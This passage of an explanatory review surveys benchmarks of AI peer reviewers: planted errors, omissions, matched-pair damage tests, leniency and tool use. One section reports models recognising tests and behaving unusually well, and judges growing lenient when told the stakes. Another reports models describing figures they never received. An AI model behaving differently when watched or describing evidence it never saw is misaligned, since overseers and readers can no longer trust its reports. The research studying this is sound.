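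Part of the gain may come simply from OpenAIReview writing many more comments, since each one is another chance to match a planted error. On a separate set of weaker papers, GPT-5.5 made about 22 comments per paper in OpenAIReview and about 7 with a single prompt. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of the extra comments were correct.

The passage-by-passage procedure hardly helped the models catch surface errors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a running summary can't help with an error that is detectable within one equation. They also ran all the models with reasoning mode off, which may have hurt detection of these errors most, since catching a flipped sign can require redoing the algebra.

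Reviewer3, a commercial system, caught 26.5% of the planted errors. It usually gives authors five to ten comments on important problems, which can't cover most of the errors in a paper that has dozens.

Pooling the detections of all six models in OpenAIReview raised the detection rate to 83.3%. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a larger gain from pooling. Working with Claude, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial tools in March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models.

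Newer models didn't always catch more errors. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and Opus 4.6 caught 59, though Litvak warns against reading much into small gaps. Litvak spot-checked the 100 planted errors but did not verify them all by hand.

*SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark, is unusual in that domain experts wrote both the research texts and the errors. The experts avoided mistakes that a reviewer could catch by looking up a fact, and *SciReview* used several leading models to sort the errors by difficulty. GPT-5.4 had the highest average detection rate, at 62%. When a single false alarm disqualified a review, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 45%. The experts also rated Gemini's reviews highest for overall quality.

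### Why the scores do not form a trend

The best scores on the first three benchmarks, in order of publication, are 39%, 51% and 72%. This increase does not show rapid progress.

| Test | Planted errors | What the reviewer returns | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, November 2025 | One per paper, model-written, easy ones removed | Up to ten passages | GPT-5, 39.1% |
| Tu and colleagues, January 2026 | More than ten per paper, model-written | All findings from one pass | GPT-5, 51.4% |
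| Nguyen and colleagues, June 2026 | Dozens per paper, model-written | Any number of comments | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, 71.6% |
| Litvak, November 2026 | Ten per paper, including deletions | A review of any length | GPT-5.5, 71% |
| *SciReview*, 2026 | A few per text, expert-written | Reported errors | GPT-5.4, 62% |

GPT-5 catches 9% of planted errors on *FLAWS* with one candidate and 39% with ten. On *PaperAudit-Bench*, it catches 51% in one pass and 62% when it works section by section. These differences come from the tests and their settings, not from improvement in the model.

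Much of the difference comes from filtering. After GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors for *FLAWS*, a new instance of the model rated most of them too easy, and Xi and colleagues discarded those. They then asked GPT-5 to find the remaining errors and removed the ones it caught, which were more than half. Only 5% of GPT-5's errors reached the final pool, compared with 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This filtering necessarily lowers scores, because it leaves only errors that a leading model has just missed.

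GPT-5 nevertheless caught 30.9% of its own surviving errors in the final test. This is partly because the final scoring was more lenient than the filter, which didn't use a judge. A model can also miss an error on one attempt and catch it on another, so a single miss is weak evidence that the error is beyond its ability. Litvak's repeated runs suggest the opposite, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell why.

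The limit on how many problems a reviewer may report matters just as much. Tu and colleagues tested models on single sections with about one error each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 45.8% of the errors when it could report only one problem and 82.0% when it could report any number, but the share of its findings that matched a planted error fell from 51.0% to 20.5%.

Li, Tang and colleagues go further and penalise every unrelated finding. Under their formula, a reviewer that identifies the target error perfectly but also reports five other problems scores less than 4 out of 100. The best model in their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 30.3. The difference between that score and Nguyen and colleagues' 71.6% mostly reflects how the two studies score long reviews.

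Progress is easier to see when old and new models are tested on the same errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort caught 56 errors and GPT-5.5 caught 71. This comparison works only while the errors are hard enough to tell models apart. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models caught nearly all of the errors right away. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades its planted errors from subtle to blatant, so it doesn't rely on one level of difficulty.

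### Missing information

To make the errors harder to detect, Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs. Another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome.

Seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had cut the disclosures about preregistration (filing the study plan before collecting the data) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

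Omissions are a demanding test of diligence because a reviewer has to know what a paper of this kind should contain and then check whether anything is missing. Still, seven errors in ten papers from one field is a small basis for a general rule. Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so there is no detection rate for omissions as a group. It is also debatable whether every missing disclosure is an error. Litvak believes that a careful reviewer would certainly have asked, but no human reviewers took the test.

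Litvak links the result to a simpler experiment. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes.

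Models found added text much more easily than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code.

They suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate one piece of text to another, because a gap contains no text for attention to act on. As evidence, they found that putting a marker at each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average. But a marker also shows the model where to look, so it would probably help whatever the cause.

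Newer models have overtaken part of this result. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun of 3,278 examples with Claude 4 Sonnet. Wizwand's leaderboard page, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* (2026), lists scores that appear to come from this rerun: 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code. The figures are somewhat uncertain because the page names the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not Claude 4 Sonnet. If they are right, finding missing lines is still difficult in code but no longer in poems.

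A model that can run an ordinary file-comparison program could solve all of these tasks exactly. Such a program would not help with Litvak's papers, because the reviewers never saw the originals and could compare each paper only with their own expectations.

Research on medical notes falls between these two cases. *One note in three* (2026) studies AI scribes, which write up a consultation from a recording. A judge reads both the transcript and the note, so it has access to the missing facts, though not in a matching text. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing. No rewording of the instructions fixed this at the judges' usual amount of reasoning.

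The judge did somewhat better when it first listed the facts that the note should contain and then checked for each one. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. The companion paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that markers are no use here, because placing one requires already knowing the answer.

Listing what a paper should contain probably works best when the requirements are standard. Tu and colleagues found that missing ethical disclosures were among the easier errors to catch in their benchmark. A reviewer can expect an ethics statement in certain kinds of papers, but it has to understand the particular study to notice that a necessary transformation is missing.

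Reviewers can get credit for finding a planted omission by chance, because they often ask for more detail. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether models notice correct items missing from lists of acceptable answers. On one set of lists, GPT-5.1 detected 64% of the planted omissions, but its false-alarm rate was 54%, so most of its apparent skill was a habit of reporting that something was missing. Similarly, a judge could count the comment "the methods need more detail" as finding a deleted sentence, unless the comment is required to identify the specific gap.

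Most benchmarks with model-written errors contain few omissions of Litvak's kind. Nguyen and colleagues' verifier generally accepts an edit only if it contradicts something else in the paper. Deleting a preregistration statement usually contradicts nothing, so the edit would fail the check.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

Requiring a planted error to create a contradiction makes it possible to prove that the error is real, but it also makes planted errors unlike many natural ones. When a researcher changes one step of a sound paper, the remaining text still fits the original version, so a reviewer can catch the change by noticing the contradiction. An author who makes a real mistake usually writes the rest of the paper to fit it. For example, if a wrong formula produced every number in the results, the formula and the results will agree.

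Some planting methods reduce this problem. Xi and colleagues let the model change several passages to introduce one error, so that the paper stays coherent. Their annotators saw no surface inconsistencies in the errors they checked. The model still can't rerun the experiments, so the data in the paper come from the sound version of the study.

Errors written by language models may also be easier for reviewers built on language models to catch. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their generator and verifier may favour mistakes that stand out to such models, in which case 71.6% would overstate how well the system catches the errors that experts care about. Their audit of 40 errors can't rule this out, because it checked whether the errors were valid, not whether they were typical.

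How many errors reviewers catch depends on who writes them. Tu and colleagues had eight models corrupt the same papers. On average, reviewers caught 62% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote and 43% of those that Grok 4 wrote. Reviewers were often more precise on errors written by the same model, which could mean that a model recognises its own style of mistake. Xi and colleagues excluded such pairings from their overall ranking. Having experts write the errors, as *SciReview* does, avoids the problem of shared habits but makes a large test expensive.

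The number of errors per paper is also artificial. A paper with 46 planted errors gives a reviewer constant signs that something is wrong, and the errors may interfere with each other. *FLAWS* plants one error per paper, which is closer to what an editor faces when deciding whether a mostly sound paper contains a fatal flaw.

An overall detection rate depends on the mix of errors the researchers planted. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 would score about 85% if Nguyen and colleagues had planted only their experimental errors, and about 47% if they had planted only their surface errors. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly across categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in published psychology papers.

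Litvak considers estimating the natural mix of errors in real papers from the AI reviewers' findings. If reviewers catch only 10% of a certain kind of planted error, then each one they find in real papers would represent about ten such errors. The method fails for the kinds of error that no system catches, which matter most here, because there are no findings to scale up. Those errors could be rare or very common.

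## Comparing reviews of sound and damaged versions

Most planted-error tests depend on deciding whether a review comment refers to the planted error. A matched-pair test instead compares whole reviews. An AI reviewer separately reviews the original paper and a copy in which researchers have damaged the reasoning. The two versions are nearly identical, so if the review of the damaged copy is harsher, the damage is the obvious explanation.

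An AI reviewer may score the damaged version of a paper lower without having noticed the damage, because AI reviewers also change their reviews when nothing important in the paper has changed. Researchers therefore need another copy of the sound version with only harmless edits, such as British spelling in place of American. A careful reviewer should react to the damage and ignore the spelling. If a reviewer's score drops by half a point for both copies, the drop is no evidence that it noticed the damage.

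### Damaging a paper's reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, applied this design to papers on AI and language processing. They treat an empirical paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding, the paper's claimed contribution. A finding is sound only if all of its conclusions are sound and together are enough to support it. Each conclusion depends on its results in the same way. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

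Dycke and Gurevych damaged only the links above the method, because assessing a method takes knowledge of the field, while checking whether the conclusions follow from the results mostly takes a careful reading of the paper. Gaps in a model's background knowledge are therefore unlikely to explain why it misses the damage.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted the chain from each paper and damaged it in up to three ways, each in a separate copy. It damaged findings by turning a correlation into a cause, swapping cause and effect, or removing a condition on the claim. It damaged conclusions by inventing an extra result. For example, it added a 7% gain that no experiment supported to a paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a maths benchmark. It damaged results by weakening or reversing them without changing the conclusion. In one table, it lowered ChatGPT's consistency score from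 0.907 to 0.807.

The four kinds of harmless edit were switching sentences between active and passive voice, swapping American and British spelling, adding small language mistakes, and changing the layout by adding blank space and moving tables and captions to the end.

This produced 391 damaged and 540 neutral versions of 133 papers, all accepted at leading conferences. The neutral edits changed more text on average (771 characters, versus 579 for the damaging edits), so a reviewer that responded only to the amount of editing would react more to the neutral versions.

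Three researchers checked a sample of 92 damaged versions and judged that about 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness. However, they often disagreed, with an agreement score of only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some edits did little more than insert the word "significant", and a good reviewer could notice such an edit and reasonably leave the score unchanged.

### No significant reaction

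Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of the original paper with the review of each edited copy on three measures: the number of comments about soundness, the share of statements about the paper that were positive, and the overall score. Damage should raise the first and lower the other two.

They tested twelve set-ups in mid-2025. Nine paired a general model with either a simple reviewing prompt or one that included the conference's guidelines. The general models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4. The other three set-ups were TreeReviewer, which splits a review into a tree of questions, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, two models that other teams had trained on peer reviews.

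None of the twelve reacted significantly more to the damage than to the neutral edits on any of the three measures. The small DeepSeek model with the simple prompt came closest. Its change in positive statements had a p-value of 0.068 after correction for the number of tests, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A test may find no effect because it is too weak to detect one. To check for this, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial ideal reviewer. For every copy, it paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper. For damaged copies, it also added a comment describing the damage and lowered the score by a random amount. The test clearly detected its reaction to the damage on all three measures.

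They also expressed each reviewer's reaction as a single number:

$$z = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{damaged}} - \Delta_{\text{neutral}}|}{\sigma_{\text{neutral}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average change from the review of the original paper, and $\sigma_{\text{neutral}}$ is the standard deviation of the changes after neutral edits, which measures how much the reviews vary when they shouldn't. Averaged over the three measures, z was 1.70 for the artificial reviewer, 0.13 for Reviewer2 (the highest of the real systems), and 0.08 for GPT-4.1.

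The artificial reviewer is a useful check, but its reaction to damage was easier to detect than a real reviewer's would be. Because it only paraphrased an existing review, its reviews of the original and neutral copies shared 96% of their combined points, compared with 27% to 57% for the real systems that Dycke and Gurevych examined. A real reviewer that noticed just as much damage would have a lower z, because its reaction would be harder to distinguish from its usual variation. The check therefore shows that the test can detect a strong reaction from a steady reviewer, but not how weak a reaction it could detect.

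The variation is itself worrying. The researchers had turned off random sampling for most of these models, but changes to spelling or layout still altered many of the points in a review. If those points came from checking the paper's argument, they should have stayed much the same.

These results are out of date. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Reviewer2 uses Llama 2, a model from 2023. GPT-5.5 has caught many planted errors in other tests, so I expect it would react more. The researchers also removed the appendices and cut off the end of any paper too long for a model to handle well. Some models may therefore never have received the damaged passage, in which case their failure to react isn't evidence about their diligence.

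### An average change and a named fault

Dycke and Gurevych chose to measure the average review because a reviewer can't mention every concern and might, for example, discuss a paper's lack of novelty instead of a weakness in its reasoning. Measuring the average review is different from checking whether a review named a particular fault, and a reviewer could do better on either measure.

Suppose an AI reviewer always makes five criticisms, all about soundness. When it reads the damaged copy, it replaces its weakest criticism with one pointing out that the 7% gain is unsupported. A planted-error test would count this as a detection, but the number of soundness criticisms stays the same.

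The main advantage of comparing reviews is that a reviewer gets no credit for complaints it makes about every paper. Suppose a reviewer always says that a paper's claims seem overstated. A generous judge who saw only the review of the damaged copy might count this as finding the fault. A matched-pair test doesn't count it, because the same complaint appears in the review of the intact paper.

Averages also obscure rare successes. If a reviewer notices the damage in one paper out of ten and takes a point off each time, its average score falls by only 0.1. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) instead checked whether reviews of 115 papers from the same dataset named the fault, and their own system named it in 27% of the papers. A reviewer may therefore catch some faults even when the change in its average score is too small to detect.

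An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, rewrote the abstracts of up to 300 papers to make them more persuasive without changing their content. Most of the AI reviewers gave slightly lower scores on average, which might suggest that the persuasive wording did not sway them. But low original scores tended to rise and high ones tended to fall.

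Chen and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are easier to sway when a paper scores badly. I suspect much of this is regression to the mean. A paper may score badly partly because a model responds poorly to its exact wording, and almost any rewording would then tend to raise the score. They turned off random sampling, which removes the variation between repeated reviews of the same text but not the variation that comes from wording. Testing neutral copies, such as ones changed only to British spelling, would help to settle the question. If those changes also raise the low scores, persuasion isn't the explanation.

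Newer models show a similar pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had AI agents rewrite 120 conference submissions without changing the reported science. The reviewers included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Low scores tended to rise and high ones to fall. On average, emphasizing the existing evidence more also raised the overall score by 0.29 points, and playing it down lowered the score by 0.30.

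This suggests that 2026 reviewers still respond to edits that they should mostly ignore. Some of the rewrites may have changed more than presentation, though, because the automatic checks covered only things like citations, equations and code. The study also included no damaged copies, so it can't show whether these reviewers would respond more strongly to a real fault.

### High scores whatever the paper

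A reviewer that gives nearly every paper the same high score is unlikely to score a damaged version much lower. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Both models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and can read images as well as text.

Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to the clear rejections, 5.4 to the borderline papers and 6.8 to the clear acceptances. Given only the text, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised the scores, and the highest group average was then 8.1.

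These two models barely separated the papers at all. Using the scale differently from people might explain their higher scores, but it can't explain this lack of separation. When Qwen2.5-VL also acted as editor, given the reviews and the full paper, its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of at least 6 did exactly as well.

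Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found the same problem in newer open-weight models and a milder form in GPT-5. They used 50 submissions to the same conference, in the versions the human reviewers saw.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 |
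| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 |

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real conference reviews. Reviews written entirely by language models gave substantially higher scores than human reviews did at every level of paper quality, and their scores hardly rose as the papers got better.

Not all models are lenient, however. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to three more recent models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a median score of 4 for rejected papers and 6 for accepted ones, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 6 and 8.

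The gap between accepted and rejected papers in this study may partly reflect revisions. As Alharbi points out, the public PDF of an accepted ICLR paper is the final version, which the authors may have improved after review, while the PDF of a rejected paper is the version the reviewers saw. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had to remove the decisions printed on the PDFs, so their models probably read the final versions of accepted papers. But revisions can't explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the rejected papers such low scores.

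Alharbi also tested the effect of changing a paper's author information, which a careful reviewer should ignore. The models reviewed each paper without author names, with authors at highly ranked universities, and with authors at invented institutions whose names sounded small. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38, and Pixtral-Large's were just as close together. The authors' prestige also had no detectable effect on how many planted errors the models caught.

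This is evidence against bias but only weak evidence of careful reviewing, because a reviewer that gives almost every paper a 7 will also pass a test for favouritism.

### Asking for a review and asking for errors

Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and left the contradicting evidence in place. For instance, a paper might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times in its abstract and report 2.25 times in its results. Alharbi doesn't report whether these errors lowered the papers' scores, but does compare an ordinary reviewing prompt with one that added an instruction to verify the paper's claims.

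| Model and input | Ordinary prompt | With instruction to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |
| Overall | 12.1% | 22.2% |

As with OpenAIReview's passage-by-passage procedure, the same models caught more errors when they had to check more. The gap between the two prompts is one estimate of the diligence left undone. If the verification prompt catches everything that the ordinary prompt does, the share of catchable errors that an ordinary review misses is

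$$\frac{22.2 - 12.1}{22.2} \approx 45\%$$

This could underestimate what the models can do. They still missed 78% of the errors when told to verify, and a more thorough procedure might have caught some of those. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), reviewing damaged grant proposals one section at a time raised the average detection score from 0.17 to 0.29, while a "council" approach left it at 0.17.

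The estimate could also be too high. The instruction was for the models to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and claims about figures with the images. Alharbi had planted errors of exactly these kinds, so the instruction was partly a hint. Alharbi also doesn't report the number of false alarms, so part of the gain may come from the models listing more problems.

The results for figures help separate ability from diligence. With the ordinary prompt, both models caught fewer errors when they had the figures. The instruction removed this difference for Pixtral-Large, which then caught 25% of errors with or without them. The model could evidently still catch these errors when it had the figures, so it seems more likely that, with the ordinary prompt, it checked the text less when it also had images. For Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction did not narrow the difference, so its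 results don't show whether the figures affected its ability or its diligence.

In an ordinary review, neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. With text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%. Pixtral-Large may have had an advantage, because it also proposed the errors and judged whether each review had found them. Alharbi rechecked 63 of those judgments by hand and agreed with 92%.

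Perhaps the clearest failure of diligence was describing figures that the models never received. The review form had a field for comments on figures and tables, and the instructions were to write "not assessable" if there were no figures. According to Alharbi's abstract, half of the text-only reviews described figures anyway. The paper doesn't break this number down or explain how it was counted, so it needs some caution. A model could have based its description on a caption or a sentence in the text. Even so, an editor reading the review would think the model had looked at the figure.

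Telling a reviewer to be strict doesn't tell it what to check. Li, Wang and colleagues found that a strict prompt lowered overall scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently change how much the reviewers responded to rewording. The prompt made the reviewers less lenient, but this doesn't show that they became more careful.

### When a reviewer recognises a test

A model told to look for errors learns that there may be some to find. It could learn the same from a clumsily planted error. If it then checks more carefully than it would in ordinary use, the test will overstate its diligence.

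There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's 2025 technical report on that model. The model recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests and would "generally behave unusually well" afterwards. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the same report that suggests this recognition helped cause the good behaviour. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model talked less about being tested and misbehaved more.

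The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently because of it, although it examined the change in behaviour in depth for just one model.

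A model's statements about being tested are also a poor guide to whether it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. In all six, internal activity differed measurably between test questions and real conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. A reviewer may therefore have detected a test even if the word "test" never appears in its working notes.

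The nearest evidence about reviewers comes from a study that told judges what their verdicts would lead to. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight judges to label 1,520 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They kept the answers the same and changed only one sentence in the instructions, which said, for example, that the model that wrote the answers would be retrained if it got low scores.

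The judges tended to become more lenient. The largest shift came when DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, was told that high scores would lead to the release of the model it was judging to millions of users. It then labelled 23.3% of a set of borderline harmful answers unsafe, down from 33.1%. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 pieces of reasoning, though the search could have missed less obvious references.

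This experiment concerns stakes rather than recognition of a test, but it suggests that a judge may be stricter in a test where nothing depends on its verdict than in real use, where a low score has consequences for someone.

None of these studies measured whether an AI reviewer checks a paper more closely when it suspects that someone has planted errors. A matched-pair test could measure this by giving a reviewer the same sound and damaged papers twice, described once as real submissions and once as test material. The errors would need to be believable. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness of being tested depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks. A reviewer could recognize even a perfectly formatted conference submission as a test if it contains a mistake that no author would make.

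## Checking whether the reviewer examined the evidence

When an AI reviewer correctly reports that a paper misquotes a source, the reviewer may have opened the source, remembered it from training or guessed. The review can read the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, some researchers look at what the reviewer did before answering. Others remove part of the evidence to see whether the verdict changes, or compare the verdict with the reviewer's own notes.

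### Tools offered and tools enforced

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* is the most detailed comparison of this kind. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. All the preprints appeared online after the tested models' training cutoffs.

Each paper had one clean copy and three damaged ones. Each damaged copy contained four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error, such as a contradiction between two sections. Across the three copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. One subtle citation error changed a figure quoted from another paper from 14.3% to 16.5%. A clear numerical error reduced a sample of 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 in the main text but not in the abstract. A blatant one put 40% of the models in one group and "the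 remaining 75%" in the other.

The researchers tested twelve AI reviewers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested with two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and almost 6,000 words of instructions, and wrote each review in a single call. Claude Code used Opus 4.7 with versions of the same two prompts and could run programs and download papers. Three of the others were publicly available reviewers.

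The twelfth was the team's own system, Skepthical, which splits the long instructions among components that always run. To check citations, one model picks out up to 13 of the paper's most important claims about other work, a program downloads the cited papers, and another model compares each claim with its source. To check numbers, two models extract the figures independently and ordinary code does the arithmetic. A computer-algebra program checks equations, and several models read the whole paper and write a general report.

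A panel of three models from different companies voted on whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers made the same judgments for one paper without seeing the votes and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited the review with finding the error but the researcher did not.

The table shows detection rates with 95% confidence intervals, first for all errors and then for citation errors alone. The intervals for citation errors are wider, up to 14 points either way.

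| Reviewer | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning | Citations, astrophysics | Citations, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% ± 6.0 | 63.9% ± 7.2 | 22.2% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% ± 6.6 | 81.1% ± 5.3 | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% ± 8.5 | 43.9% ± 6.1 | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% ± 9.1 | 72.2% ± 6.1 | 20.9% | 57.8% |
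| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% ± 5.8 | 11.1% ± 5.8 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% ± 5.7 | 51.1% ± 5.6 | 11.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% ± 6.3 | 34.4% ± 8.6 | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% ± 5.0 | 73.3% ± 8.6 | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% ± 6.2 | 76.7% ± 5.6 | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% ± 6.4 | not run | 8.9% | not run |
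| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% ± 1.4 | 1.7% ± 1.7 | 0% | 0% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% ± 2.5 | 2.8% ± 1.9 | 0% | 0% |

With the same model and tools, the long prompt raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32.2 points in astrophysics and 38.9 in machine learning. The astrophysics logs help to explain the increase. With the short prompt, the agent read the PDF and replied. With the long one, it typically worked for nine turns, and it wrote and ran 21 multi-line checking scripts across the whole set of papers. With the short prompt it wrote none, although it had the same tools and had been told that it could use them.

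Tool access alone did not help. With the short prompt, Claude Code caught fewer errors than a single call to the same model, by 7.9 points in astrophysics and 9.4 in machine learning. With the long prompt, it caught 7.8 points more in astrophysics. The gains there were on errors in numbers and mathematics, which a script can check. In machine learning, the difference was too small to matter.

Much of the improvement came from telling the reviewer what to look for. On its own, a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error and gave a short example of each produced 24.3 of the 32.2 points gained in astrophysics and 32.3 of the 38.9 in machine learning. Like Alharbi's instruction to verify claims, this prompt was partly a hint, since it described the errors that the researchers had planted. The long prompt's other 5,000 or so words helped most by reducing false alarms. On the clean astrophysics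 papers, 16.7% of Claude Code's reports were false with the 471-word prompt and 3.5% with the long one.

### Opening the cited paper

Claude Code could have downloaded the papers whose contents it was checking, but its logs show that it never did. Skepthical cannot skip this step. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 21 of the 45 citation errors, while Claude Code with the long prompt caught 12. In machine learning, Claude Code was slightly ahead.

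A reviewer that doesn't open a source has to rely on what it already knows. To find out how much this mattered, Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude sort the citation errors by what a reader would need to catch them. General familiarity with the field was enough for some errors, such as crediting a well-known method to the wrong source. These made up 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

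This explains some of the difference between the fields. With the long prompt, the three models working in a single call caught on average 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. If the machine-learning errors had been the same mix as the astrophysics ones, the models would still have caught 39.6%. The mix therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain:

$$\frac{47.4 - 39.6}{47.4 - 16.7} \approx 25\%$$

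The rest came from higher detection rates within each group, including for errors that seemed to require reading the source. The most likely reason is that the models have memorized far more of the machine-learning literature. The machine-learning errors may also have been easier, because a different model wrote them. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Skepthical, which opens the sources in both fields, hardly improved after adjustment for the mix.

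In machine learning, reviewers working from memory scored as well as one that opened the sources. But memory does not help them when a source is too obscure or too recent for them to know, and the detection rate does not reveal this weakness.

Even an enforced check covers only what the system selects for checking. Skepthical's citation component identified 11 of the 21 citation errors that the system caught in astrophysics, and the other ten appeared only elsewhere in the review. Most of the errors the component missed were in claims it had never selected. Without the component, Skepthical might have caught only those ten citation errors, fewer than Claude Code did.

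### Severity and false alarms

Grading the errors by severity also shows which kinds of reading a reviewer does. In machine learning, leaving aside two systems that caught almost nothing, the reviewers caught more of the blatant citation errors (52%) than the subtle ones (22%), as expected. Detection rates for general errors did not rise steadily with severity, at 71% for subtle errors, 45% for clear ones and 81% for blatant ones.

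The "subtle" general errors were things like typos and repeated words, while the "clear" ones included references to evidence that the paper doesn't contain. A reviewer can spot a typo by reading a single sentence, but has to look through the rest of the paper to discover that a promised result is missing. A reviewer that reads every sentence attentively but never compares two sections could therefore do better on the subtle errors than on the clear ones.

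The researchers measured false alarms on the clean copies. Because these were real preprints, a reported fault could be genuine, so they counted only reports that their checks found clearly false. In astrophysics, false reports made up less than 9% of the total from every system except the two small open-weight ones. In machine learning, the three single-call models with the long prompt had rates of 11.5% to 22.7%. Reports about mathematics were the least reliable. Among those from the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general reports.

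Skepthical's own rates were low, at 2.8% and 4.0%, but the researchers used its mathematics component to decide which reports about mathematics were false. A fault that this component had confirmed during the review would probably pass the same test again, which gives Skepthical an advantage over the other systems. The models that assessed general reports disagreed with each other fairly often, and no person checked their decisions.

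### Trusting an incomplete record

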